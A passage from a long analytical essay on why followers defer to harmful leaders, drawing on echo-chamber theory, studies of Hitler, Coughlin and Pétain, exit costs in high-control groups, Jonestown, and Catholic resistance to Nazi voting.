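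Nguyen notes that echo chambers closely resemble cult indoctrination as Singer, Langone and Lifton described it. He acknowledges that many scholars of religion reject that description, but says his argument does not depend on whether it is accurate. Stein, a manipulation theorist, thinks that fear makes cult members less able to think clearly, whereas Nguyen thinks that members of an echo chamber may reason well from bad starting points. Such a member distrusts the wrong people, but his reasoning is similar to that of an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany, who would have been right to distrust most of the people around him.

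If this is correct, members should be able to give reasons for what they believe and should take criticism seriously when it comes from someone they already trust. Derek Black's story fits this prediction. His neo-Nazi father groomed him to lead the movement, and he had his own radio following as a teenager. At college almost everyone shunned him, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust him, left the movement and spent years rebuilding his worldview. Nguyen concludes that an outsider has to win a member's trust before facts can do much to change the member's mind. But the story fits Stein's theory equally well, since she also expects a close relationship outside the group to free people.

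### Buchanan on decent people with false beliefs

A person with perfectly decent moral principles can still do terrible things if he is wrong about the facts. Allen Buchanan developed this thought into what he calls social moral epistemology, the study of how institutions help or hinder people in forming the beliefs they need in order to act well. Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, argues that practical ethics has neglected how false factual beliefs can subvert morality. The reasoning is roughly this:

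1. People need factual beliefs in order to apply their moral principles.
2. They take most of these beliefs from experts whom they cannot check, and they rely on institutions such as universities and professional bodies to tell them who the experts are.
3. If those institutions endorse false experts, people with decent principles will do wrong, often with a clear conscience.
4. Improving people's principles will not prevent this, so protection has to come from better institutions.

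His main example is eugenics, especially the practice of forcibly preventing people judged unfit from having children. Eugenics was respectable in the United States in the early 1900s. *Eugenics is having a quiet revival* (Lazarus, 2026) describes how leading academics, philanthropists and physicians promoted the claim that Jewish, Italian and Slavic immigrants were biologically inferior. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to let Virginia sterilise people it classed as "feeble-minded".

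Buchanan, in *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2007), holds that eugenicists considered individual rights but discounted them on the word of bogus experts. The more common view is that they went wrong by caring about the good of society and ignoring rights. Justice Holmes's opinion in *Buck v. Bell*, which *Defending eugenics* quotes, supports Buchanan to some extent. Holmes reasoned that a country may call on its best citizens to give their lives in war, so it may demand a smaller sacrifice from others to avoid "being swamped with incompetence". This danger was imaginary, but eminent scientists had vouched for it, and anyone who believed them could find the comparison with soldiers persuasive.

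But Holmes also wrote that the people he would sterilise "sap the strength of the State", and that they often would not feel the sacrifice. This sounds like contempt as well as bad biology. Forst (2021) raises a similar objection to Buchanan's later work in *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It*, asking how firmly someone can grasp justice if he is blind to injustice. People who already look down on a group may be quicker to believe experts who call it inferior, in which case their false beliefs result partly from bad motives. Buchanan's earlier work with colleagues suggests that factual error was not the whole problem. According to *The problem with reproductive freedom*, they argued that eugenic programmes failed to share the burdens and benefits of controlling reproduction fairly, which is a moral failure.

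The conclusion about institutions also needs more support. The philosopher Stephen Kershnar, commenting on Buchanan's article, objected that it gives no argument that closer attention to institutions would have prevented the error. The criticism is fair, because the institutions that endorsed eugenics included universities, doctors and the Supreme Court. They were also slow to correct the error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, involuntary sterilisation of women labelled "feeble-minded" did not officially end in some states until the 1970s. Buchanan shows that good intentions are not enough protection, but not which institutions would do better.

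### Followers who had warning signs

Critics object that these arguments excuse too much. The philosopher Quassim Cassam imagines a man, Oliver, who believes the September 11 attacks were an inside job. Cassam attributes this belief to Oliver's intellectual vices, which include gullibility about conspiracy websites and cynicism about newspapers. Oliver could have read better sources and noticed that his own had been discredited.

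Nguyen answers with the case of a teenager whose parents and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. She looks for new sources, investigates them and judges them by what she already believes, as everyone must, and this leads her further astray. It is hard to blame her. But he thinks an adult who has many good sources and abandons most of them for the comfort of a group is often to blame. Hayashi, who was an established doctor when he joined Aum, is much more like this adult than the teenager.

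Buchanan (2025), in *Responsibility for Ideological Beliefs*, also thinks people can be to blame for what they believe. He adds that those who culpably create a corrupting environment are to blame too, and that their guilt can reduce or even cancel that of the people they mislead. Asahara's guilt might therefore lessen Hayashi's, depending on how much Hayashi could have seen for himself.

Warning signs are also harder to recognise from inside a group that has explained them away in advance. This is a good reply when the warnings come from outsiders, such as newspapers or worried relatives, but a much weaker one when they come from the follower's own conscience. Hayashi reportedly looked at the commuters, remembered that his work was to save lives, and hesitated. He did not need an expert to tell him what sarin would do to them, and as a doctor he understood well why people should not be poisoned.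 In Raz's terms, the order was a clear mistake, which he could have rejected without first working out what was wrong with Asahara's teaching.

Corrupted sources can explain how Hayashi came to trust Asahara, and perhaps why he thought the group was in danger, but they do much less to excuse what he did on the train. They are a far better excuse for Aum's ordinary members, most of whom knew nothing of the plan.

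## How much a leader's own persuasion matters: evidence from demagogues

Shoko Asahara's followers might have devoted themselves to some other guru if he had never existed. One of them, Ikuo Hayashi, had already tried another Buddhist group. The four views differ on how much the leader matters. If groups manipulate people into submission, or if people reasonably trust the wrong source, a leader can win over people who would otherwise have lived differently. If followers mostly choose what suits them, a leader mainly gathers people who were already willing. The engaged followership view falls in between, since followers must care about the cause, but someone has to persuade them that it demands terrible things.

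We can't know what Hayashi would have done without Asahara. The influence of demagogues is easier to study, because elections record how each district voted, and a leader reaches some districts and not others. Because leaders go where they expect to do well, researchers look for natural experiments, in which chance or something close to it decides who is exposed to the leader. When they can't find one, they compare places the leader visited with places he was about as likely to visit but didn't.

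### Speeches and marches in Germany

Adolf Hitler looks like the clearest case of a speaker who built a movement by his own persuasion. In 1925 Bavaria and many other German states banned him from speaking in public, and attendance at Nazi meetings fell. In the six years after Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, Hitler made 455 public appearances before at least 4.5 million people in total. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to over 37 percent in July 1932.

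Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether the speeches caused the rise. They recorded where and when he spoke, and then took three steps:

1. They estimated how likely Hitler was to visit each of about 1,000 counties, using such facts as the size of the electorate, the previous Nazi vote, the distance to an airfield and whether Joseph Goebbels had spoken there too.
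2. They paired counties within ten kilometres of a speech with counties that had been about as likely to get a visit but had not had one. They left out places just beyond the ten kilometres, since people there might have travelled to hear him.
3. They compared how much the Nazi vote changed in each county of a pair from one election to the next. Lasting differences between the two counties therefore drop out.

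Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically significant. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the party grew most, it gained less in the visited counties than in the others. Only the presidential runoff of April 1932 showed a significant gain from the speeches, and that gain was far too small to change the outcome.

The weakest assumption is that people in the unvisited counties had not been exposed to the speeches, since they could have read about one or heard about it from a relative. If they changed their votes as a result, the comparison understates the effect. Selb and Munzert think this unlikely, because the press was regional, the Nazis' national newspaper sold few copies and most other media were hostile. In their most detailed data, from 1930, the small effects they found faded with distance from the speech.

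Other Nazi events did win votes. In April 1932 the party held two big marches through Hamburg, a stronghold of the labour movement. *Going Viral* (Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues, 2025) traced the routes from police records and compared 622 voting precincts across six elections. The Nazi vote share rose almost 2 percentage points more along the routes than in the least exposed precincts, which made the party's gain there about a fifth larger than average.

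The marches increased the number of precincts with very high Nazi support but drove voters away where support was low, leaving the city more divided. Hitler's speeches may also have gained votes in some places and lost them in others, which could produce an average effect near zero.

Caprettini and colleagues also found that support for the Nazis spread to people who had not seen the marches. They used deaths from the 1918 influenza epidemic to work out which neighbourhoods were in contact with each other, assuming that the flu reached closely connected areas at about the same time. Precincts away from the route also swung towards the Nazis if the flu data linked them to precincts on it. This indirect effect made up as much as half of the total and lasted at least a year. However, areas that caught the flu together may simply have had similar jobs and housing, so they might have moved towards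 the Nazis together anyway. The direct effect rests on a safer assumption, that precincts on the route would otherwise have changed in the same way as the rest, but this could also be wrong if the party chose streets where it expected to gain.

The Hamburg study is good evidence that a visible movement attracts support, but it does not measure a leader's own persuasiveness. Of the 13,000 people who marched, 9,300 were party members. Onlookers could see how many of their neighbours had joined, but the march taught them nothing about how well Hitler spoke.

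### A weekly voice on the radio

Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, had about 30 million weekly listeners in the mid-1930s. He began broadcasting in 1926 and turned to politics when the Depression came. In 1933 he supported President Franklin Roosevelt under the slogan "Roosevelt or Ruin". By 1936 he was calling the president a liar controlled by bankers and communists. He changed the slogan to "Roosevelt and Ruin" and helped found a party to oppose Roosevelt.

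Wang (2021) found in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* that Coughlin's attacks reduced Roosevelt's vote in 1936. The study used differences in radio reception caused by terrain. For example, two counties may be equally far from a transmitter, but one gets a poor signal because a ridge stands in the way. Wang calculated the signal each county would have received over smooth ground and held it constant, so that only the effect of the terrain was left. Wang (2020) reports in *Technology, Media, and Political Change* that this remaining difference was unrelated to how counties had voted in the past or to a long list of their other characteristics.

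Roosevelt's share of the vote was 2.4 percentage points lower where Coughlin's radio signal was stronger by one standard deviation, a measure of how much counties typically differed. The effect was larger in counties with more Catholics. Stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect, so radio in general was not the cause. A comparison of each county's vote in 1932 and 1936, before and after Coughlin changed sides, confirmed the result.

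To compare Coughlin with other broadcasters, it is not enough to compare votes, because a programme with few listeners cannot change many votes however persuasive it is. Researchers therefore calculate a persuasion rate. This is the share of people who changed their behaviour because of a message, out of those who received it and would not otherwise have done what it urged. For 1,000 voters, the calculation for Coughlin runs roughly as follows:

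1. Without his broadcasts, about 707 of them would have voted for Roosevelt.
2. A signal one standard deviation stronger adds about 121 regular listeners.
3. If those listeners are typical voters, about 86 of them would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt.
4. Roosevelt loses 24 votes, and 24 is 28 percent of 86.

In the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang compares this with about 11 percent for Fox News and between 6 and 20 percent in most studies of news media. That would make Coughlin exceptionally persuasive, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 46 percent. The calculation also assumes that only regular listeners changed their votes. If they persuaded their neighbours, as may have happened in Hamburg, some of the 24 lost votes came from people who never tuned in, and the rate among listeners was lower than estimated.

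The design depends on the terrain having affected the vote only through Coughlin's signal. That assumption is a little less certain because the effect grew after Coughlin lost his airtime in 1940, to about 3 points in the elections of 1940 and 1944. Wang sees the increase as lasting influence, and the effect did drop sharply after Roosevelt, Coughlin's main target, died in 1945. But it might also mean that these counties had some other grievance against Roosevelt. That grievance would have to have arisen after 1932, since their earlier votes show no sign of it.

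Even with that doubt, Coughlin is the best evidence here that a leader can change minds. Zablocki suggested that uncritical followers change position only after their leader does. Coughlin publicly went from supporting Roosevelt to opposing him, and the counties with the best reception of his broadcasts then turned against Roosevelt too. If he had only attracted people who already disliked the president, it should have made no difference to their votes whether hills blocked his signal. His influence seems to have gone beyond voting. By the late 1930s he was openly antisemitic, and cities with better reception were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation.

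But Coughlin did argue for his change of position. He said that Roosevelt had failed to drive out the bankers and had surrounded himself with communists. Some listeners may have weighed these arguments and found them convincing, though many were false, while others may have simply taken a priest's word. We can't tell the two groups apart from voting records. Wang found that the broadcasts had less effect in counties where more people could read, perhaps because people there could check Coughlin's claims against other sources.

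### Trust earned in another field

Wang thinks people trusted Coughlin on economics partly because he was a religious authority. In France, Marshal Philippe Pétain had an even stronger claim to trust as the hero of the 1916 battle of Verdun. In 1940 he took power and led a government that collaborated with Nazi Germany.

In *Heroes and Villains*, Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2023) tested whether places with a wartime connection to Pétain were more willing to follow him. The French army rotated its regiments through Verdun to rest them, so it was largely chance whether a regiment fought there in the roughly two months when Pétain was in direct command or later, under other generals. Each regiment had originally recruited from a home area. Using a French intelligence list of about 95,000 collaborators, the researchers found that the home municipalities of regiments that had served under Pétain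 at Verdun later produced 7 percent more collaborators per head.

*Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports no significant increase where regiments had served under Pétain elsewhere, or at Verdun just after his promotion. Cagé and colleagues conclude that both the leader and the veterans mattered. A war hero has shown, at great risk, that he puts his country first, so people may believe him when he recommends something they would normally find repugnant. Men who had shared his victory could vouch for him at home, and had reason to defend him because his disgrace would tarnish their own record.

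Nguyen asks how people choose a moral guide when they cannot judge the guide's moral advice directly. One answer is that they rely on something they can judge, such as courage in battle or devotion to the Church. But Pétain's success at Verdun was very poor evidence that he could judge whether France should help the Nazis.

The finding about collaborators has drawn serious criticism from French historians, quoted in a blog post by Gelman (2024). They pointed out that the army had thoroughly mixed its regiments by 1916. They looked at infantrymen from one year's intake who had enlisted in Châteauroux, home of the 90th infantry regiment, and died by the end of 1916. Only 10 percent were in the 90th when they died. The historians also distrusted the list of collaborators, because little is known about who compiled it and it attributes 9,403 names to one fascist party that had an estimated 40,000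 to 50,000 members.

Cagé and her colleagues replied that mixing the regiments would make the true effect look smaller, so finding any effect showed that the true one was strong. Gelman accepts that random mixing should weaken the result on average, but adds that when the real signal is weak, noise and other differences between regions can easily outweigh it. The list contains only about 2.4 collaborators per municipality, so the 7 percent could reflect who got onto the list rather than who collaborated.

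The statistical evidence is also fragile. In *Back to normal*, Weakliem (2024) reanalysed the same data with a model that allows for collaborators recruiting others in the same town. His estimate was similar, at about 9 percent more collaborators, but the plausible range ran from slightly fewer to about 22 percent more. He concluded that there was "only weak evidence, at best" for the effect.

His objection does not apply to the results on voting. The municipalities linked to Pétain voted much like others in 1914 but later moved to the right. In 1936 Pétain gave a front-page interview against the left two days before the second round of an election, and these municipalities swung 7 percentage points from left to right in the week between the rounds. That looks like people following a leader's cue, but their vote for the left was already 11 percent lower in 1919, long before Pétain openly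 espoused authoritarian views. Something else may therefore have been pushing these places to the right, and the mixing of the regiments is a problem for this comparison too.

### Why the effects differ

Coughlin, and perhaps Pétain, influenced people more than Hitler's speeches did. Repetition may explain the difference, since Coughlin spoke to the same households every week for years, while most places Hitler visited got a single speech between elections. But places where Hitler spoke three or more times did not respond differently from places where he spoke once, so if repetition matters, it probably has to be much more regular than even a busy speaking tour.

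Prior standing fits the cases better. Coughlin's listeners and Pétain's veterans had reasons to trust them before either man asked for their political support, whereas Hitler had no comparable reputation outside politics. But Coughlin had a weekly radio programme as well as a priest's authority, and there are too few cases to tell how much each contributed.

A leader's persuasion may also matter more when his opponent doesn't respond. Before the 1932 runoff, President Hindenburg restricted campaigning to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances. Selb and Munzert suggest that the speeches worked this time because the campaign was short and one-sided, so their effect had little time to wear off. This is plausible, but they tested several elections and outcomes, so the one positive result could be luck. When they looked only at speeches made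 in the last weeks before each election, the results were inconclusive.

Radio gives better evidence. Selb and Munzert summarise a 2015 study by Adena and colleagues, who found that before 1933, when German radio mostly supported the government, places with more exposure to it gave the Nazis less support. Soon after the Nazis took control of the stations, the relationship reversed. Hitler had not become a better speaker in the few months before March 1933, but his opponents could no longer reply on air. A demagogue can also succeed without a monopoly, though. Coughlin took votes from Roosevelt even though American listeners could hear Roosevelt on the radio too.

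### What remains unexplained

All four studies compare places that were more exposed to a leader or movement with places that were less exposed, so any influence a leader has equally across the whole country cancels out. Suppose Hitler's fame added ten percentage points to the Nazi vote in every county and his visits added nothing more. Comparing counties would then show no effect, even though the party owed him a large part of its vote. Cagé and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat their figures as a minimum.

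Selb and Munzert show that Hitler's speeches in a district won few extra votes there, but not that the Nazis would have done as well without him. So they go too far when they say their findings cast doubt on the importance of charismatic leaders to populist movements. They also accept that his speeches may have raised money and recruited members. Recruitment matters for moral deference because a committed member gives up far more of his own judgment than someone who votes for a party once because he has lost his job.

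The bans on Hitler's speaking might allow a better test of his wider influence. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, but Prussia kept its own until November 1928, so a researcher could compare how party membership grew in each state before and after its ban ended. However, Bavaria was the party's home ground, and the surviving samples of membership files are too small to detect local changes just after a speech.

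Measuring Hitler's influence, however precisely, would not show whether people accepted his reasons or just his word. To learn that, researchers would need to question a living leader's followers before and after he reversed himself on a moral issue. They could tell some followers, chosen at random, only that he had changed his mind, and give others his reasons as well. A third group would hear the same reasons from someone they had no special loyalty to. If followers changed their views as much without his reasons as with them, they were deferring to him. If they changed as much when the other speaker gave the reasons, the argument had persuaded them and the leader added little. If only those already leaning toward his new position changed their views, he was mostly attracting people who were ready to agree. The researchers would also have to follow people long enough to see how they acted,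 since agreeing with a leader in a survey is much easier than joining a militia for him.

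## Does the freedom to leave protect followers?

A member who turns against the leader of a high-control group may have to give up a home, a job and a family, while a voter who turns against a demagogue can vote for someone else at the next election. Many political theorists still treat the freedom to leave as the main protection for people in such groups. It could help members escape a leader who demands something terrible, or deter him from demanding it.

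### Hirschman on exit and voice

The idea that followers can restrain a leader by leaving comes from economics. Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that a firm loses customers when its product gets worse, and that its managers learn from the lost income that they need to fix the problem. Members who leave a church or a party can have the same effect. Managers learn more from complaints, since people who leave need not say why, and they take a complaint more seriously if they know the person could go elsewhere.

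But easy exit can also remove an organisation's best critics. When a school declines, the parents who care most about it, and who would have pushed hardest for reform, are often the first to move their children. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's further point that the people running a complacent monopoly may want to give a few awkward critics a way out.

Suppose 60 of a group's 100 members support the leader's new demand and 40 oppose it. If 30 of the opponents leave, opposition falls from 40 percent to 14 percent (10 people out of 70), although nobody has changed their mind. The leader may be glad to see them go, since in Iannaccone's theory strict groups gain from losing half-hearted members. Exit should therefore restrain a leader only when he needs the people who are leaving. A leader who depends on donations from a large membership has more reason to worry about departures than one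 who wants a few dozen devoted followers.

Hirschman thought loyalty could help, because loyal members try complaining before they leave. But organisations that make leaving very hard usually suppress complaint too. His examples of organisations that allow neither were totalitarian parties, terrorist groups and criminal gangs. He later wrote that his book had generally assumed people lost nothing by leaving unless loyalty stood in the way. That assumption fits switching brands of soap much better than leaving a religious community.

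### What leaving costs

Jared Bok's *Religious Exit Costs* (2025) defines exit costs as the penalties that members suffer, or expect to suffer, if they leave. A member who wrongly believes she will lose everything has as strong a motive to stay as one who is right. Zablocki's *Exit Cost Analysis* separates external costs from internal ones.

External barriers to leaving include a lack of money, housing and work. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes members who have given the group all their assets and rely on it for a job and a home. Many have also cut off their old friends, so they have nobody to stay with. Some groups also shun or harass people who leave.

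Shame is one internal barrier to leaving, because it is humiliating to admit being wrong about the major decisions of one's life. Another is fear of divine punishment, which Gordey (2008), in *Religious Disaffiliation of the Second-Generation from Alternative Religious Groups*, lists among the reasons people stayed in the groups they grew up in.

These barriers to leaving need different remedies. A spare room and some money can give a follower somewhere to live, but they do little for someone who expects God to punish her for leaving.

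### How and why people leave

Leaving is still common. CREST reports that people often leave extremist groups voluntarily and that many high-demand groups have high turnover even when their total membership stays the same. Barker's figures for the Unification Church show the same pattern.

Some people leave after a single event, such as seeing abuse, noticing that the leaders do not live by their own teaching, or receiving an order they believe is wrong. Others leave gradually, and their beliefs may weaken before or after they stop taking part. A few stay on the margins for years, and CREST notes that these members sometimes criticise the group's outlook and help to improve it. In Hirschman's terms, they can use voice because they are already close to exit.

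People who leave over an immoral order have kept some moral judgment of their own. But leaders rarely give such orders to newcomers. In its article on "cult careers", CREST points out that leaving gets harder over time, as members marry and have children inside the group and lose touch with people outside it. By the time a leader trusts members enough to ask them to commit a crime, they will often find it very hard to leave. Ikuo Hayashi, for example, had been in Aum for about six years when he was asked.

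### People who grew up in the group

Some converts can return to the life they had before they joined, but people who grew up in a group usually have no earlier life to return to. *Born into Deviance* (Shoenberger and Grayburn, 2016) compared former members of both kinds. Both kinds gave similar reasons for leaving, including disillusionment with leaders and failed teachings or prophecies, but experienced them differently. According to Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016), those who grew up in a group found it harder to break with their families, especially their parents, and many put off leaving for that reason. Many also felt they struggled more with jobs, dating and college. Most kept a religious faith of some kind.

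In *Second-Generation Religious Cult Survivors*, Matthews (2017) studied 15 people who had left and identified further difficulties, including poor education and a lack of support outside the group. Gordey found similar obstacles in published autobiographies, and some less obvious ones. Some writers had stayed because they still believed, had been happy there in some ways, or had misunderstood the cause of their bad experiences.

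Autobiographies are a poor guide to how common any of this is, since publishers prefer dramatic stories and people who stayed seldom write them. But the basic difference between the two generations doesn't depend on evidence from autobiographies. Iannaccone can say that converts chose a strict group because they valued what it offered, but that explanation doesn't apply to children raised in one.

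### Is a right to leave enough?

Political theorists disagree about how much a right to leave is worth when leaving is this hard. The debate began with minority cultures, and *Multiculturalism and feminism* (Reitman, 2005) introduces it through the titles of two earlier works. Susan Okin asked in 1999 whether multiculturalism was bad for women, and Chandran Kukathas asked in 2001 whether feminism was bad for multiculturalism.

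Kukathas's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People should be free to live with others on terms that the rest of society dislikes.
2. A group has authority over its members only because they accept it.
3. Members who could leave but stay are accepting it.
4. So the state should protect the right to leave and otherwise let the group run its own affairs.

Parekh explains in *Varied Moral World* that this is a middle position among liberals. Some liberals ask only that a group keep the peace and refrain from murder or incitement. Will Kymlicka asks for much more, including basic liberties and equality between the sexes inside the group.

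Okin replies in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), mainly by attacking the third step. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn to defer to the people above them, so the members with the most reason to leave are the least able to. Even a woman who could manage outside may have to choose between accepting everything the group demands and giving up the people and the faith that make up her life, so her staying does not show that she agrees.

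Kukathas distinguishes between being unable to do something and having to give up a great deal to do it. He also worries that a state with enough power to reform every group would be a more dangerous authority than most of the groups. But in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), he accepts that the nature and scope of a right to leave depend on the group, the society outside it, and the role and status of the person who wants to leave. This concedes a good part of Okin's case, because her complaint was about role and status.

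American law contains both ideas. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. *The Right to Exit Religion* (Rothschild, 2025) argues that courts and scholars have overlooked another part of the decision, under which such exemptions must not unduly restrict members' ability to leave. Its case study of the Hasidic community in New York shows how schooling and custody disputes can make that ability illusory. For example, a mother who expects to lose her children if she leaves can hardly use her right to do so.

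Okin has the stronger argument about what staying proves. Kukathas's worry about the state is still serious, but a government can require schools to teach children enough to earn a living elsewhere without interfering with the group's doctrine or choosing its leaders.

### Jonestown

Jim Jones founded the Peoples Temple in Indiana (in 1953, according to Barker) and later moved it to California. Many members were poor and black, and many others were young idealists who admired his work for racial equality. In 1974 the group began to build a farming settlement, Jonestown, in the jungle of Guyana. Most members moved there in mid-1977, as a magazine prepared to publish an exposé.

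The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Assassination of Representative Leo J. Ryan and the Jonestown, Guyana Tragedy* (1979) describes how Jones had made leaving difficult long before the move to Guyana. Members gave as much as 25 percent of their income and signed over their property. They signed confessions to theft and other acts, or blank pages that someone could fill in later, and the Temple used these against people who left. Defectors suffered break-ins and received threats of beatings and death.

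In Guyana, members were also far from home and isolated. Some members' relatives accused Jones of confiscating passports. Inside the settlement, aides would criticise him in conversation to see who reported it, and children informed on their parents. As a result, members who wanted to leave could not safely find out who else wanted to.

Peoples Temple maintained that members were free to leave and to disagree. Its *Draft of Reply to Charges by Concerned Relatives* claimed that anyone could walk off the site at any time, and that a free train ran from the nearby port almost every day. The Temple admitted reading members' mail but denied that it generally censored it. Its *Refutation of Blakey affidavit* added that Jones had always encouraged disagreement.

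American officials found little to contradict this. The FBI investigated one complaint and dropped it because it found no evidence of forced confinement. Consular officers who visited on November 7, 1978 reported in a cable, which the US Department of State released in 2014, that they saw no barbed wire or guards. They did not have time to visit the residential cottages, and the House investigators concluded that Jones staged a show for selected visitors. The officials were also looking for physical confinement, which Jones hardly needed to hold people who had no money and whose families lived in the settlement.

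Some people did get out. Deborah Layton Blakey joined at 18, she recalled in the *Affidavit of Deborah Layton Blakey*, and became one of Jones's trusted aides. In May 1978 she defected in Georgetown, the capital, with the help of two American consular officials. Before flying home, she swore a statement that Jones planned a mass suicide by poison and that others would kill members who refused, and she gave this as part of her reason for leaving (Blakey, 1978). Her husband, mother and brother remained in the group.

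*Jonestown Community Responds to Blakey Defection*, on the research website Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple, treats the day the settlement learned that Deborah Layton Blakey had left as the point when its decline became steep. *The Defection of Deborah Layton Blakey*, on the same website, records that investigators later found handwritten notes in which members fantasised about killing her. But Jones was also fighting a custody case over a small boy, and members' relatives had begun a public campaign against him, so her departure was only one of several pressures.

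On November 17, Leo Ryan, a congressman from California, arrived with journalists and some of the relatives. He told about 900 residents that many of those he had spoken to thought Jonestown was the best thing that had ever happened to them, and the crowd gave him a standing ovation. That evening one member slipped a reporter a note asking to leave. By the next afternoon about 15 people were ready to go.

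A man attacked Ryan with a knife as the party was preparing to leave. At the airstrip, Temple gunmen killed Ryan, three members of the press and one of the defectors. Blakey's brother, who had pretended to be a defector, opened fire inside one of the planes. Back at the settlement, the poisoning began at about 5 p.m., before the gunmen returned. There, 909 people died, including Jones and about 300 children. The House investigators called the deaths "mass suicide/murder".

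Fewer than 2 percent of the residents had asked to leave with Ryan. Some of the others were probably content, and the investigators reported that many elderly members preferred Jonestown to the poor housing they had left in San Francisco. But anyone who wanted to go had to reveal it in a place full of informers, to visitors who would be gone in a day. Fifteen people took that risk, and there is no way to know how many others wanted to leave.

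Followers' departures did not discipline Jones in the way Hirschman's theory would suggest. He was highly agitated after the party left, but the departures may not have caused the killings. Blakey had warned of the plan six months earlier, and according to unconfirmed reports, a large shipment of cyanide was in Jonestown two days before Ryan came. At most, the departures determined when Jones carried out the plan.

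### Deprogramming and practical help

If members cannot leave on their own, their families may be tempted to remove them by force. CREST describes deprogrammers using physical control and mental intimidation to put captives through "thought-reform", which is close to what the deprogrammers accused the groups of doing. A captive who gives in may just be deferring to the deprogrammer instead.

There are no good figures comparing how similar members fare after deprogramming, voluntary counselling or practical help. Without them, success rates for deprogramming would mean little, because so many members leave anyway. Suppose 60 of 100 deprogrammed members quit for good, but 50 of them would have quit within two years without any help. The deprogrammer has then kidnapped 100 people to free 10 who would have stayed and get another 50 out sooner. Some of the 40 who return may also be harder to reach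 than before, as Barker reported. An abduction gives members good reason to believe a leader who has warned them that their families are enemies.

CREST recommends making it easier for members to leave. A friend or relative can offer a temporary place to stay, and other former members can provide company. Many people joined because they wanted to improve the world, so it can help to show them a less harmful group with similar ideals. They also need a way to leave without public humiliation. Similarly, in Künstler's comparison of Milgram's experiments, far fewer people continued to the end when they could stop without a confrontation.

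These recommendations come from research on how people leave, and nobody seems to have tested them in a trial. They are still the better choice, because offering a member a spare room does little harm if the member turns it down. The main weakness of such an offer is that it cannot reach someone in a jungle settlement whose leaders read the mail.

### Which costs matter most, and when exit hardens a group

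The prospect of losing other people seems to be the most important obstacle to leaving in ordinary cases. It keeps second-generation members from leaving their parents, and converts who have dropped their old friends have nowhere to go. The loss of money and housing comes next, partly because people without friends need them more. Physical barriers and violence are much rarer, but where they exist they can outweigh everything else.

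This ranking is tentative because it relies heavily on interviews with people who left. A barrier that stops almost everyone from leaving, as fear of damnation might, would rarely appear in those interviews.

Departures can make a group more extreme because the critics leave, as Hirschman argued, or because the members who stay feel betrayed and become more hostile. The danger seems greatest when the leader is already telling followers that they are under attack, the person who leaves takes accusations to the authorities, and those who remain cannot easily leave. All three were true of Jonestown after Blakey left. Aum's heavy loss of members from May 1995 is a poor comparison because the police arrested Asahara that month.

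To find out which obstacles keep people from leaving, researchers would need to follow everyone in a group for several years and ask them privately, more than once, whether they wanted to leave and what was stopping them. They could also look for cases where only one obstacle changes. For example, if a charity opened housing for former members in one city and departures rose there but not in the group's other branches, a lack of housing had probably been keeping people in.

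The same questionnaires could show why a group becomes more extreme after a wave of departures. If the group's average view shifted but each remaining member's views stayed the same, the change came only from losing moderates. If the remaining members became more extreme, the departures or the leader's response to them had probably changed their minds. Few high-control groups would agree to such a study, though the Unification Church did agree to Barker's.

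## Do rival authorities protect followers?

A follower who cannot leave may still be safer if she also trusts someone who will tell her that the leader is wrong. Most of Milgram's participants stopped before the end when two experimenters contradicted each other, but they had no lasting loyalty to either man. A much larger case is Germany in the early 1930s, where the Catholic Church told about a third of the population not to vote for Adolf Hitler.

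### The bishops' ban and the Catholic vote

After the Nazi Party won 18.3 percent of the vote in September 1930, Germany's Catholic bishops forbade Catholics to join the party or vote for it, and threatened to excommunicate those who disobeyed. Parish priests often went further. One reportedly told the village of Waldsee that there was no bigger sin than voting for Hitler. The Protestant Church, by contrast, told its clergy to stay out of politics. Catholics also had their own party, the Centre Party, which priests had urged them to support for decades.

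The Nazis did far worse in Catholic areas. Spenkuch and Tillmann (2014), in *Elite Influence?*, compared 982 counties in the November 1932 election, the last that was clearly free. Religion alone accounted for about 40 percent of the differences between counties in the Nazi vote, whereas Hitler's speeches had barely affected the vote. Spencer (2020), in *Article Note*, reports that the figure for religion is 58 percent in the version they published in 2018.

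But Catholic counties were also more rural and had less unemployment. Some researchers had argued that Catholics voted differently only because the Nazis had little to offer farmers there. Spenkuch and Tillmann used a 1555 treaty to separate the effect of religion from the effects of these circumstances.

The Peace of Augsburg ended two decades of religious conflict by letting each prince choose the religion of his territory. Subjects who refused to convert could sell their property and leave. Only about a tenth of the population took a lasting interest in the Reformation, yet up to four-fifths were Protestant by the end of the sixteenth century, so most had converted because their ruler did. Germany had more than a thousand territories, and the treaty left a religious patchwork that had largely survived in 1932, when a voter might be Catholic because of a feud between two princes almost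 four hundred years earlier.

The calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Spenkuch and Tillmann classified each county by the religion of whoever ruled it around 1624.
2. Where the ruler had been Catholic, the Catholic share of the population was still about 43 percentage points higher than in similar counties with a Protestant ruler.
3. The Nazi vote in those counties was about 12 points lower, on the most cautious estimate.
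4. If the ruler's religion affected the vote only by making more of the residents Catholic, 43 extra Catholics per 100 voters meant 12 fewer Nazi votes. Each Catholic was therefore about 28 points less likely to vote Nazi. The full calculation gives 27.5.

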